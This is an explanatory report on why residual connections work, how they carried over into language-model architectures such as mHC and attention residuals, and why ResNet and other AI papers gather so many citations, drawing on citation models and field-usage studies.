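Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a network with 1,202 layers. Its training error was below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than that of the 110-layer network and even the 32-layer one. They blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images, and they had not used dropout. Adding layers had again increased the test error, but this time the training error stayed low. Residual connections made very deep networks trainable but did not guarantee that the extra depth would help.

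### The 1 in the gradient

A few months later the same four researchers worked out how signals travel through a stack of residual blocks. Let x<sub>a</sub> be the input to an early block and x<sub>b</sub> the input to a later one. Each block adds its own output to what it receives, so:

x<sub>b</sub> = x<sub>a</sub> + S

where *S* is the sum of the outputs F(x) of all the blocks in between. The chain rule then gives:

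slope of the loss at x<sub>a</sub> = slope of the loss at x<sub>b</sub> × (1 + slope of S with respect to x<sub>a</sub>)

The 1 comes from the shortcut, which carries the slope at the later block directly to the earlier one, whatever the weights in between. The two terms in the brackets would cancel only if the slope of *S* were −1 for every picture in a training batch. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) considered this unlikely in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*.

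Suppose *F* has a slope of 0.01 in each of 54 blocks. Without shortcuts, each block multiplies the signal by 0.01, so it is practically zero when it reaches the first block. With shortcuts, each block multiplies the signal by 1.01, which makes it about 1.7 times as large overall. Adding 1 to each slope keeps the signal from vanishing, but the signal can still grow. With slopes of 0.1, it would become about 170 times as large.

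The formula is exact only if the shortcut copies its input and nothing happens after the addition. The original ResNet applied a ReLU after each addition, so the formula describes it only approximately. If each shortcut instead multiplied its input by 0.9, the 1 in the formula would become 0.9 to the 54th power, or about 0.003.

Kaiming He and colleagues tested such changes on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has 54 blocks, and reported the median of five runs. They counted any test error above 20% as a failure.

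| Shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| Plain copy | 6.61% |
| Half the input, added to half of F | 12.35% |
| Learned gate on the shortcut only, best setting | 6.91% |
| Learned gates on both the shortcut and F, best setting | 8.70% |
| Learned 1 × 1 convolution | 12.22% |
| Dropout on the shortcut | Failed |

The plain copy was the simplest option and the most accurate. Several alternatives have more weights and could learn to act as plain copies, yet their training error was higher, so they must be harder to train rather than more limited in what they can represent. The learned convolution had slightly improved the 34-layer ImageNet network, which has only 16 blocks, but it made results worse when the signal had to pass through 54 blocks.

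The team also moved batch normalisation and the ReLU to the start of *F*, so that nothing follows the addition. This lowered the 110-layer network's error from 6.61% to 6.37%, and a 1,001-layer network with the new design reached 4.62%.

The formula explains why very deep residual networks remain trainable and which shortcuts work badly. Because the 34-layer plain network's gradients had not vanished either, the formula doesn't explain why it did worse than the 18-layer one.

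### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) offered a different explanation in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. At each block, a signal can go through *F* or take the shortcut. Three blocks therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and the 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet give about 18 quadrillion. On this view, a ResNet resembles a large collection of shallower networks that share weights.

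To test this, Veit's team deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining them. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, because the only path from input to output ran through that layer. In the 110-layer ResNet, deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the feature maps had a modest effect.

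Deleting one block removes half of the paths, and the rest still work. Deleting ten leaves only about one path in a thousand, and the error rose to around 20%, from about 6% for the full network. The error also rose gradually when the team swapped the order of the blocks. Groups of separate networks also lose accuracy gradually as members are removed.

More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of the network's 54 blocks. But Veit and colleagues found that the gradient along a single path shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks on it. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then retrained the network using a random 23 blocks for each batch, which made most of the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% with ordinary training, a difference too small to be meaningful.

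Veit's team concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by providing short paths, not by carrying the gradient through the full depth. This is compatible with the Microsoft team's finding that gradients in its plain networks were healthy. Veit's team measured single paths inside a trained ResNet, while the Microsoft team measured the whole gradient in plain networks, which had batch normalisation but no shortcuts. The path measurements therefore show what trains a ResNet, but they are not evidence about what went wrong in plain networks.

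If many short paths matter most, a shallow network with more branches should do as well as a deep one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this by giving each block several functions side by side and adding their outputs. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a 110-layer ResNet with as many weights. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block was worse, at 7.37%. Branches can therefore replace much, but not all, of the depth on this small task.

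In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2017), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed that successive blocks refine the same estimate instead of producing a new description at each layer. That would also explain the result of the deletion test, because the next block can still use an estimate that missed one round of refinement.

### Smoother loss surfaces

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss. The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. Gradient descent moves downhill, which is easier in a smooth valley than on ground full of ridges and pits.

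Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, drew such landscapes for ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers, and for the same networks without shortcuts. They started from the trained weights, chose two random directions and computed the loss at many points along both. They scaled each direction to match the size of the trained filters, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged but would make the landscape look flatter in one layer and steeper in the other.

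Without shortcuts, the landscape went from nearly bowl-shaped to chaotic as the networks became deeper. With shortcuts, it stayed smooth. This fits the Microsoft team's guess that gradient descent makes very slow progress in deep plain networks, and the 56-layer network without shortcuts did need a smaller step size to train at all. But each picture shows only two directions, for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, and only the area around the end point of training. It also doesn't explain how shortcuts keep the landscape smooth.

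According to all of these explanations, shortcuts make a deep network easier to train, but none fully accounts for the degradation problem. The method became standard before anyone understood it well.

### Highway Networks and the priority dispute

ResNet was not the first very deep network with shortcuts. In May 2015, seven months before the ResNet paper appeared, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) presented a similar design in *Highway Networks*. Each layer of a highway network computes:

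y = H(x) × T(x) + x × (1 − T(x))

Here H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute, and T(x) is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. The layer copies its input when T(x) is 0 and acts as an ordinary layer when T(x) is 1. The gate's bias typically starts at −3, which makes T(x) about 0.05, so about 95% of the input passes through unchanged.

Srivastava and colleagues trained plain and highway networks with 10 to 100 layers to read handwritten digits. The plain networks became much harder to train as they got deeper, but the highway networks did not. The ResNet paper cites this work as one of two earlier reports of the degradation problem. The team had also started training a 900-layer network, which was going well but had not finished when they wrote. Their fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), followed in July.

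Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that ResNet is a highway network whose gates are always open, and that both descend from LSTM, which he co-invented. An LSTM carries its memory from one step of a sequence to the next through a link with a weight of 1, so the training signal can travel back over many steps without fading. Highway networks use a similar link between layers, and their designers say that LSTM inspired the gates. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) presents a timeline of the idea. According to *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's essay on Schmidhuber's priority claims, he considers the idea 24 years older than ResNet, which would date it to 1991.

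The ResNet paper describes highway networks as concurrent work and compares the two designs. It points out that the gates in highway networks have weights and can close the shortcut, and that a layer no longer learns a residual when this happens. ResNet's shortcuts have no weights and never close. The paper adds that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains at extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers.

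"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" describes highway networks as concurrent work, which is generous to ResNet because the highway paper appeared seven months earlier. Its claim that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains from extreme depth is better supported. The 100-layer highway network fitted its training digits only about as well as a 10-layer plain network did. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network had 19 layers and an error of 7.54%, while one with 32 layers had an error of 8.80%. But the 32-layer network had only about half as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

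Whether ResNet is a special case of the highway network depends on which highway formula is used. The most general version has a separate gate for the shortcut, and setting both gates to 1 gives exactly H(x) + x. Srivastava's team built networks with a single gate, which makes the weights on H(x) and x always add up to 1, so the closest they can come to ResNet is half of each. Veit and colleagues call the designs equivalent at that setting, but in the Microsoft team's tests the half-and-half shortcut had a 12.35% error, nearly twice that of a shortcut that passes x unchanged. Learned highway-style gates had an 8.70% error, even after a search for the best starting value.

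ResNet's own designers ran those tests and fitted the gates into a network built for plain shortcuts, so the results may understate what highway networks could do. Even so, they suggest that removing the gates was an improvement. Schmidhuber has a good case that his group first had the general idea of carrying a signal past many layers. The Microsoft team found a simpler version and showed that it made networks more accurate on the field's most important benchmarks. Later authors mostly cite that version, much as they cite AlexNet instead of DanNet.

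### Residual connections in language models

In June 2026, ResNet won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which goes to papers presented at CVPR ten years earlier. BestHub reports that it was one of two winners. A committee chooses the winners, according to the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *Longuet-Higgins Prize*, so the prize reflects specialists' judgement as well as a paper's citation count. Microsoft Research pointed to the role of residual connections in modern AI systems when it marked the award. Most of those systems do not use the original image network.

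The transformers behind language models are the main example. After looking up the embedding of each word, a transformer applies two kinds of layer in turn. An attention layer brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward layer processes each word separately. Each layer adds its output to what it received, just as a residual block does:

x<sub>l+1</sub> = x<sub>l</sub> + F<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>l</sub>)

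The final vector for a word is therefore its embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The functions inside the blocks have changed greatly since 2015, but the addition has kept its original form, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *mHC*. Most models also normalise the input to *F* but not the running total, which resembles the Microsoft team's second design.

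The plain sum gives every layer's output a weight of 1, so in very deep models the total tends to grow with depth and each new contribution becomes a smaller part of it. If 100 layers each added a vector of the same size and direction, the last would supply only 1% of the result. Later layers have to produce larger outputs to have much influence, which can make training unstable. Each layer also receives only the total, so it cannot retrieve an earlier layer's output separately.

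### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer takes a learned mixture of the streams as input and adds its output back to all of them. Between layers, learned weights also mix the streams with one another.

The mixing brings back the problem of shortcuts that alter a signal instead of copying it. Xie and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model of this kind with 27 billion weights and calculated that its mixing tables together could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000. The model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

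Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every number in a mixing table to be zero or more, and every row and column to add up to 1. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The new values are 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. Any sequence of such steps also preserves the total, so signals can move between streams without growing or fading overall. The program enforces the rule only approximately, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns 20 times, but this reduced the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6.

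The table gives scores for three versions of the 27-billion-weight model.

| Test | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement came from having several streams, while the constraint mainly made training stable. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to the training time. Other developers have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that has four streams and also rescales the layers' outputs to prevent extreme values in deep networks.

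The additional streams make models harder to study. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most methods for analyzing what happens inside a language model assume a single residual stream, so they do not apply directly to models with several.

### Choosing among earlier layers

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, proposed a different change in March 2026. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), its Kimi Team replaced the plain sum with a weighted average:

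input to layer *l* = α<sub>0</sub> × embedding + α<sub>1</sub> × output of layer 1 + … + α<sub>l−1</sub> × output of layer *l* − 1

Each layer computes its own weights α by comparing a learned vector with every earlier output and applying softmax to the results, so the weights add up to 1. The weights also depend on the text, so a layer can give an early output a large weight for one word and almost none for another. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that training starts with equal weights for all earlier outputs.

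Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory and communication when a model is spread over many processors. The practical version therefore groups the layers into about eight blocks. Inside a block, the layers still add their outputs as in ResNet, and the weighted average applies only to the blocks' totals. In the Kimi Team's experiments, this version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation, and it slowed the finished model by less than 2%. The team also used it in a model with 48 billion weights, which did better than the ordinary version on every test they tried.

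A second group of developers reported similar gains in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). In their tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, the block version improved scores by about 3 points on a difficult set of exam questions and by 4.9 points on school mathematics. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines the two approaches, with several parallel streams and a learned choice among earlier outputs.

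## Why did these papers collect so many citations?

AI research has grown so much since 2012 that a well-known AI paper now has far more researchers who might cite it than it would have had twenty years ago. This growth helps explain why AI papers outrank papers from other sciences, but not why ResNet has about twelve times as many citations as the second word2vec paper, since researchers in the same growing field were citing both.

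### More papers and longer reference lists

Geoffrey Hinton told *Nature* that AI papers have a natural advantage in citations because the field has advanced so quickly this century and produced so many papers. His remark appears in *《自然》独家发文：21 世纪被引用最多的文章* (张, 2025), a Chinese digest of the journal's analysis. In *Scientific American*, Kaiming He likewise linked Yoshua Bengio's million citations to the growing popularity of machine learning.

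Submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for computing, physics and mathematics, show how fast the literature is growing. They rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. 闻 (2026) reports that submissions in the AI category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

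Some of this growth raises citation counts without adding research. 闻 notes that arXiv's complaints include "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several papers and submit them separately. Each paper has its own reference list, so a single study that uses a ResNet can add three or four citations instead of one.

Reference lists have also become longer. The average article had about ten references in 1955 and in the early 1960s, according to *Evaluation by Citation*. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* found that by 2010 the average ranged from fewer than 24 in materials science and engineering to more than 33 in biology and history. Longer lists multiply the effect of publishing more papers. If a field publishes twice as many papers and each has 50% more references, the field's papers contain three times as many references.

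AI's citation lead is recent, and the field's growth is a plausible reason for it. The same study found that the median computer science paper from 2009 had 4 citations after five years, compared with 9 in biology and 13 in environmental science.

But growth cannot be the whole explanation, given the timing. The surge of 2024 to 2026 came too late to have much effect on *Nature*'s ranking of April 2025, and arXiv's monthly submissions had only doubled in the eight years before it. Long-paper submissions to one of the main language conferences, held by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), grew faster, from 692 in 2015 to 4,407 in 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025). But AlexNet's yearly citations rose about fiftyfold from 2013 to 2018. 张 adds that *Nature* commissioned an analysis that adjusted for some of these factors, and that ResNet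 was still on the all-time list.

A field's growth may also help its leading papers more than the rest. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, according to ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging*. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% received around 9% of the citations and the bottom half received 44%. At more than 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half 20%, possibly because nobody can read that many papers and researchers rely on the well-known ones. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans accept that time could instead have caused both the growth and the concentration, as young fields gradually settle on a shared set of key papers.

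### Methods and discoveries

*Nature*'s top 25 omits some of the century's most famous science, including the first mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, although it does include a 2004 paper on graphene. Most of the listed papers cover methods, software, statistics or guidelines. Misha Teplitskiy, a sociologist of science, told the journal that scientists say they value methods, theory and discoveries alike, but they cite methods more.

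The second paper in the ranking was written because a reviewer objected to a reference. About 25 years ago the pharmaceutical scientist Thomas Schmittgen submitted a paper with data from quantitative PCR, a technique for measuring the amount of DNA in a sample. He had analysed the data with equations from a technical manual, and the reviewer said a paper could not cite a user manual. Schmittgen contacted the person who had devised the equations, and the two of them published the equations in 2001. Web of Science has since recorded more than 162,000 citations to their paper. Biologists would probably have used the equations anyway, but without the paper they would have had nothing to cite.

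The scikit-learn paper, fifteenth in the ranking, similarly gives users of a free software library something to cite. It has more than 50,000 citations, or about 100,000 in Google Scholar. Robin Haunschild, one of the specialists who analysed the 2023 references for *Nature*, advised: "if you write an influential program — write a paper about it". *Top 100 papers of all time* describes a similar pattern in biology, where editors who commissioned laboratory protocols noticed that the papers behind common ones, such as a protocol for isolating RNA, had remarkably high citation counts.

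A method can be useful to people who study different things, whereas a discovery mostly interests people working on the same subject. Researchers can also start to report a method routinely. The oldest paper in the top 20 for 2023 is a 1981 article on statistical models of hidden factors, such as the intelligence that may lie behind a person's test scores. Its co-author David Larcker told Van Noorden that many researchers came to report the paper's measure regularly as this kind of analysis spread.

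Of the eight AI papers in *Nature*'s top 25, all but the 2015 review present a method, a dataset or software. This helps explain why AI does so well compared with physics or biology. It explains less about why only a few AI papers become famous, since most of them propose a method.

### Code, weights and baselines

Researchers adopt a method more readily when they can download it, as they could with Krizhevsky's convolution code and the word2vec vectors. Microsoft also released the trained weights of its ResNets. The widely used deep learning libraries PyTorch and Keras now include ResNets trained on ImageNet photographs, so a researcher can load one with a line or two of code and continue training it on other pictures.

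Researchers may cite ResNet for two reasons. Some use it as a component, as the Microsoft team did in its object detector. Others propose a rival network and need a familiar baseline to compare it with. Once most papers in an area report a comparison with ResNet, reviewers expect one, so even researchers who think ResNet is out of date have to cite it.

Word2vec is some of the best evidence that software matters. Researchers chose it even though well-tuned count-based methods did almost as well, as Levy and Goldberg found. The other AI papers with very high citation counts in OpenAlex fit the pattern too. The Adam, batch normalisation and U-Net papers all describe parts that a researcher can add to a system without redesigning it.

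Citation totals include both papers that used a ResNet and papers that only mention it, so it is hard to say how much of ResNet's total reflects use. Background mentions probably make up a larger share of AlexNet's citations. By 2018 few researchers who wanted an accurate network would have chosen AlexNet over a ResNet, yet AlexNet received almost 15,000 citations that year. Many of them probably came from introductions that date the rise of deep learning to 2012. The share of background mentions may also have grown for word2vec and GloVe after language models replaced fixed word vectors.

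### How success breeds success

A heavily cited paper is easier to find, and the people who find it may cite it too. Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), called this cumulative advantage and illustrated it with urns. Each urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and a player draws one at random. A red ball counts as a success, and the player puts it back with another red one and draws again. If the ball is black, the player moves on to the next urn.

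The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. In general, the expected number of urns with at least *n* successes is:

number of urns ÷ (n + 1)

Out of 1,000 urns, about 500 have at least one success, 100 at least nine, 10 at least 99 and one at least 999. The urns all start out identical, so chance alone produces the few very high counts. Very unequal citation counts therefore don't by themselves show that the most-cited papers are much better than the rest.

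Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, applied a more general version of Price's model to citations. Each new paper cites a certain number of earlier ones, and the chance that it picks a given paper is proportional to:

k + r

Here *k* is the number of citations the paper already has and *r* is a constant that gives uncited papers a chance of being cited. For papers on networks, Newman estimated *r* at 6.38, so a paper with 100 citations is about 17 times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none.

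In the model, the earliest papers in a field collect far more citations than later ones. With Newman's estimates, a paper published when 1% of the field's papers are out should collect about 226 citations on average, and one published at the halfway point fewer than 5. The 2,407 network papers in the study came close to the predicted pattern. The first 10% averaged 101 citations, the next 10% averaged 26, and the last 10% averaged 0.08.

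Other studies of physics support the idea. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compared pairs of papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and attributed the gap in citations to which paper was published first. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) looked at Barabási and Albert's paper on scale-free networks, in which a few points have very many links. Barabási and Albert's paper had almost 12,000 citations, nearly ten times as many as the trend among later papers on the subject would predict.

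In deep learning, however, first movers often received fewer citations than later papers. DanNet came before AlexNet, highway networks came before ResNet, and researchers had used word vectors for two decades before word2vec. Newman's other results suggest why. He found no first-mover effect for papers on neural stem cells in adults, because the subject belonged to a larger field with many earlier papers to cite. Computer vision was also an established field in 2012. Even in network research, some late papers were cited far more than the model predicts, which Newman took as a sign that researchers pay at least some attention to content.

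### Two papers of different fitness

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, added content to the model by giving each paper a fitness, which stands for how strongly researchers respond to it. The number of citations a paper has at time *t* after publication is:

c(t) = m × (e<sup>λΦ(z)</sup> − 1), where z = (ln t − μ) ÷ σ

The constant *m* is the average number of references in a paper, which Wang's team set at 30. Fitness, λ, decides how many citations the paper gets in the end. Immediacy, μ, decides how soon they come, and longevity, σ, how slowly interest fades. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*, so it rises from 0 towards 1 as the paper ages. The final total depends only on fitness:

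total citations = m × (e<sup>λ</sup> − 1)

Suppose two papers both have an immediacy of 7.38 and a longevity of 1.2, the values Wang and colleagues fitted to a real physics paper with time measured in days. One has a fitness of 1 and the other a fitness of 3.

| Time since publication | Citations, fitness 1 | Citations, fitness 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 4.4 years | 19 | 104 | 5.4 |
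| 10 years | 34 | 258 | 7.6 |
| In the end | 52 | 573 | 11.1 |

The fitter paper starts with about three times as many citations as the other and ends with eleven times as many. The gap widens because each citation makes the next one more likely, an effect called cumulative advantage.

By the same formula, ResNet would need a fitness of at least 8.9 to reach its 224,554 citations in OpenAlex, and the second word2vec paper would need at least 6.4 to reach its 18,086. A fitness 1.4 times as high is enough to produce twelve times as many citations, so ResNet need not have been nearly twelve times as useful.

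The formula also suggests how growth in the literature can favour the leading papers. Fitness in this model is relative and includes the literature's growth rate. If faster growth raised every paper's λ by 20% and nothing else changed, the weaker paper in the table would end with 70 citations instead of 52 (up 35%), and the stronger one with about 1,070 instead of 573 (up 87%). This agrees with what Chu and Evans found in electrical engineering.

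Wang's team tested the model on papers in the Physical Review journals. Using only a paper's first five years of citations, it predicted a range for the paper's total by year 30. The actual total fell within that range for 93.5% of papers from the 1960s. In another test, papers with a fitness of about 1 from three journals of very different prestige had nearly the same totals after 20 years, although those in the leading biology journal *Cell* gained their citations faster. This suggests that a prestigious journal speeds up recognition but adds little to the final count.

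The model is weakest for the kind of paper this report covers. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) studied 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s and found that those with the most citations after 50 years had not stood out in their first ten. Models of this type are therefore very likely to fail for them. In *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, Guo and Suo (2014) argue that Wang's team also solved the equations incorrectly, though that would not affect how well the curve fits the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot predict a late revival, such as that of the 1997 LSTM paper.

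Fitness also doesn't explain why researchers respond to a paper. Wang's team calculates it from the paper's citations, so saying that ResNet leads because of its high fitness only restates that it leads.

### Copied, unread and missing references

Cumulative advantage can arise even if nobody is impressed by a paper. If an author copies a reference from another paper's list without reading the cited work, a work that appears in 1,000 lists is 1,000 times as likely to be copied as one that appears in a single list. Copying therefore produces almost the same pattern as Price's model, and it favours papers like AlexNet that appear in a great many introductions.

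Recent preprints show that some authors barely check their references. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* reports on a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints posted in 2025. arXiv now threatens to suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, including invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). Invented references don't add to ResNet's citation count, but an author who doesn't notice one probably hasn't read the real papers in the reference list either.

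Copying citations from other papers also makes omissions hard to correct. Once most introductions credit AlexNet for convolutional networks on graphics cards, an author who takes citations from those introductions may never come across DanNet. The same habit probably helped ResNet collect more citations than highway networks.

Other ideas lose citations because they are too well known. *Chinese Interpreting Studies*, which examines citation habits among researchers of spoken translation, calls this obliteration, meaning that scientists absorb a finding into general knowledge so completely that they forget its source. The 1986 backpropagation paper is an example. Part of ResNet's influence may be going uncited for the same reason. Anyone who builds a language model uses residual connections, but because these are part of the transformer, many developers probably cite only the transformer paper.

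### The short memory of AI research

AI researchers mostly cite recent work, a habit that those who study it call citation amnesia. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 fields. In AI, the average age of a paper's references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. Nguyen and Eger found no such trend in mathematics or physics, according to *Citation Amnesia* (2024).

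Nguyen and Eger do not consider the tendency to cite recent papers a bias. If a field doubles in size every two years, half of its papers are less than two years old, so even a researcher who picked references at random would cite mostly new work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) suggests that imitation also plays a part. Many highly cited language papers of the past decade cite work from a narrow range of years, and their readers may have picked up the habit.

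AI researchers tend to cite recent papers, so those from the 2010s gain citations at the expense of those from the 1980s and 1990s. This must have helped AlexNet and ResNet at first, but it now works against them. In 2022, ResNet was about as old as the average reference in an AI paper and AlexNet was three years older, which may be one reason why AlexNet missed the top ten for 2023. But recency cannot explain why researchers cited AlexNet more than DanNet, or ResNet more than highway networks, since the papers in each pair appeared within about a year of each other. Researchers also still cite the LSTM paper, which is much older.

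### Why these papers lead within AI

Most AI papers have benefited little from the field's growth. Ma and colleagues collected 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences held between 2014 and 2024. These papers averaged 109 citations each, and ResNet's total in OpenAlex is about 2,000 times that. Papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations averaged 230 citations, but half had 35 or fewer. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) likewise found that a few papers dominate citations in computer vision and machine learning.

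This inequality seems to be greater in AI than elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compared papers that use AI with other papers in the same scientific disciplines. About 20% of the AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers. In every discipline it examined, citations were spread more unequally among the AI papers than among the others.

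The most informative comparisons are between papers that had the same opportunities. VGG came out a year before ResNet, did the same job and was also free to download, yet it has only a third as many citations. Growth, the preference for methods and free software cannot explain much of that gap. A more likely reason is that ResNet made fewer errors and needed less computing. Highway networks and DanNet both came out before their rivals, but neither had results as convincing on the field's most important benchmarks.

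AlexNet and ResNet each won the contest that computer vision researchers cared about most, by a wide margin and with a design that others could copy. That probably gave them their early lead, and cumulative advantage then made the lead much larger than the difference in quality. Word2vec fits this explanation less well because it won no comparable contest. Its citation count is also much lower. Fewer researchers worked on language than on computer vision in the 2010s, but it is not clear how much of the gap that explains.

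## How much do other sciences cite and use these papers?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to break down ResNet's or AlexNet's citations by field, so the share that comes from outside computer science is unknown. The closest substitute is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), in which Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues study which trained models researchers cite and use. They collected 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which they define as models that are expensive to train but easy to reuse for many tasks. Their list includes AlexNet and ResNet but leaves out designs that came without trained weights, such as the original transformer.

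### Mentions and uses

Trišović's team used a language model to classify, from the three sentences surrounding each citation, whether the citing researchers had only mentioned the cited foundation model, used it unchanged or trained it further. The team then corrected the totals for estimated errors. In 2024, 2.5% of all scientific publications only mentioned a foundation model, 1.1% used one unchanged and 0.3% trained one further.

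Over the previous five years, only about 38% of citing papers used a model they cited, so counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated use by 160%. If ResNet is typical, most of its citations are background mentions or comparisons. Its share of users could be higher than 38%, though, because it is so easy to download. The method also misses papers that cite a model once in the introduction and use it later without repeating the citation.

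The table shows how many papers in each field used or adapted any foundation model in 2024, and which model was most popular from 2019 to 2024. BERT is a language model, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins.

| Field | Papers using any model | Most-used model | ResNet's share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 38% | BERT | Not in top three |
| Computer science | 19% | ResNet | 12% |
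| Engineering | 4.3% | ResNet | 14% |
| Mathematics | 2.1% | ResNet | 19% |
| Environmental science | 1.9% | ResNet | 13% |
| Biology | 1.7% | AlphaFold 2 | 6% |
| Psychology | 1.1% | BERT | 7% |
| Medicine | 1.0% | ResNet | 14% |
| Chemistry | 0.9% | AlphaFold 2 | Not in top three |
| Economics | 0.9% | BERT | 8% |
| Materials science | 0.6% | ResNet | 13% |
| Physics | 0.5% | ResNet | 16% |

ResNet came first in seven of the 12 fields, six of them outside computer science. The database lists it as ResNet-152, but the figures probably include smaller versions. In papers published since 2023, AlphaFold 2 has overtaken it in materials science, and ResNet has dropped out of the top three in economics.

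A model can be the most used in a field and still appear in few of that field's papers. Only 1% of medical papers used any foundation model in 2024, so perhaps one in several hundred used a ResNet. By comparison, Trišović and colleagues quote an estimate that about 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy. Still, the scientific literature is large, and they estimate that 60,500 papers used a foundation model unchanged in 2023 and another 20,700 adapted one.

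Trišović's team counted a paper in every field that its database assigned to it, and field labels are also imprecise. For example, the top two papers in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) describe programs that play the board game Go.

Other citation studies also find that methods flow mainly from computing to other fields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that machine learning papers influence many branches of engineering and natural science, including biomedical and environmental engineering. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that AI-based papers in other fields cite computer science nearly as often as they cite all other outside fields combined.

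### The spread of deep learning up to 2018

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, used word2vec to study an earlier stage of this spread. To choose search terms that would find deep learning papers in Web of Science, they trained skip-gram vectors on 197,439 arXiv abstracts, grouped the terms with similar vectors and took 30 phrases from the group that contained "deep learning". A search for these phrases found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018.

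Most of these documents probably concern older and smaller networks. A search for "deep learning" alone found 15,085, and adding "neural network" raised the total to 219,782. In neuroscience, "neural network" can also mean a network of brain cells. Bianchini and colleagues report that the trends across fields were similar when they used only phrases beginning with "deep".

In 2018, deep learning papers made up 2.6% of papers in technology, 1.02% in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences. From 2017 to 2018, these shares grew by about 18%, 42% and 47.3% respectively, so growth was fastest in the life sciences, where deep learning was least common.

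Life scientists also seem to have become less dependent on computer scientists. In 1990 about 70% of the life science documents appeared in publications that Web of Science also classed as computer science, but by 2018 about 20% did. Bianchini's team suggests that the two groups had to work closely at first, before deep learning became part of ordinary research in each field.

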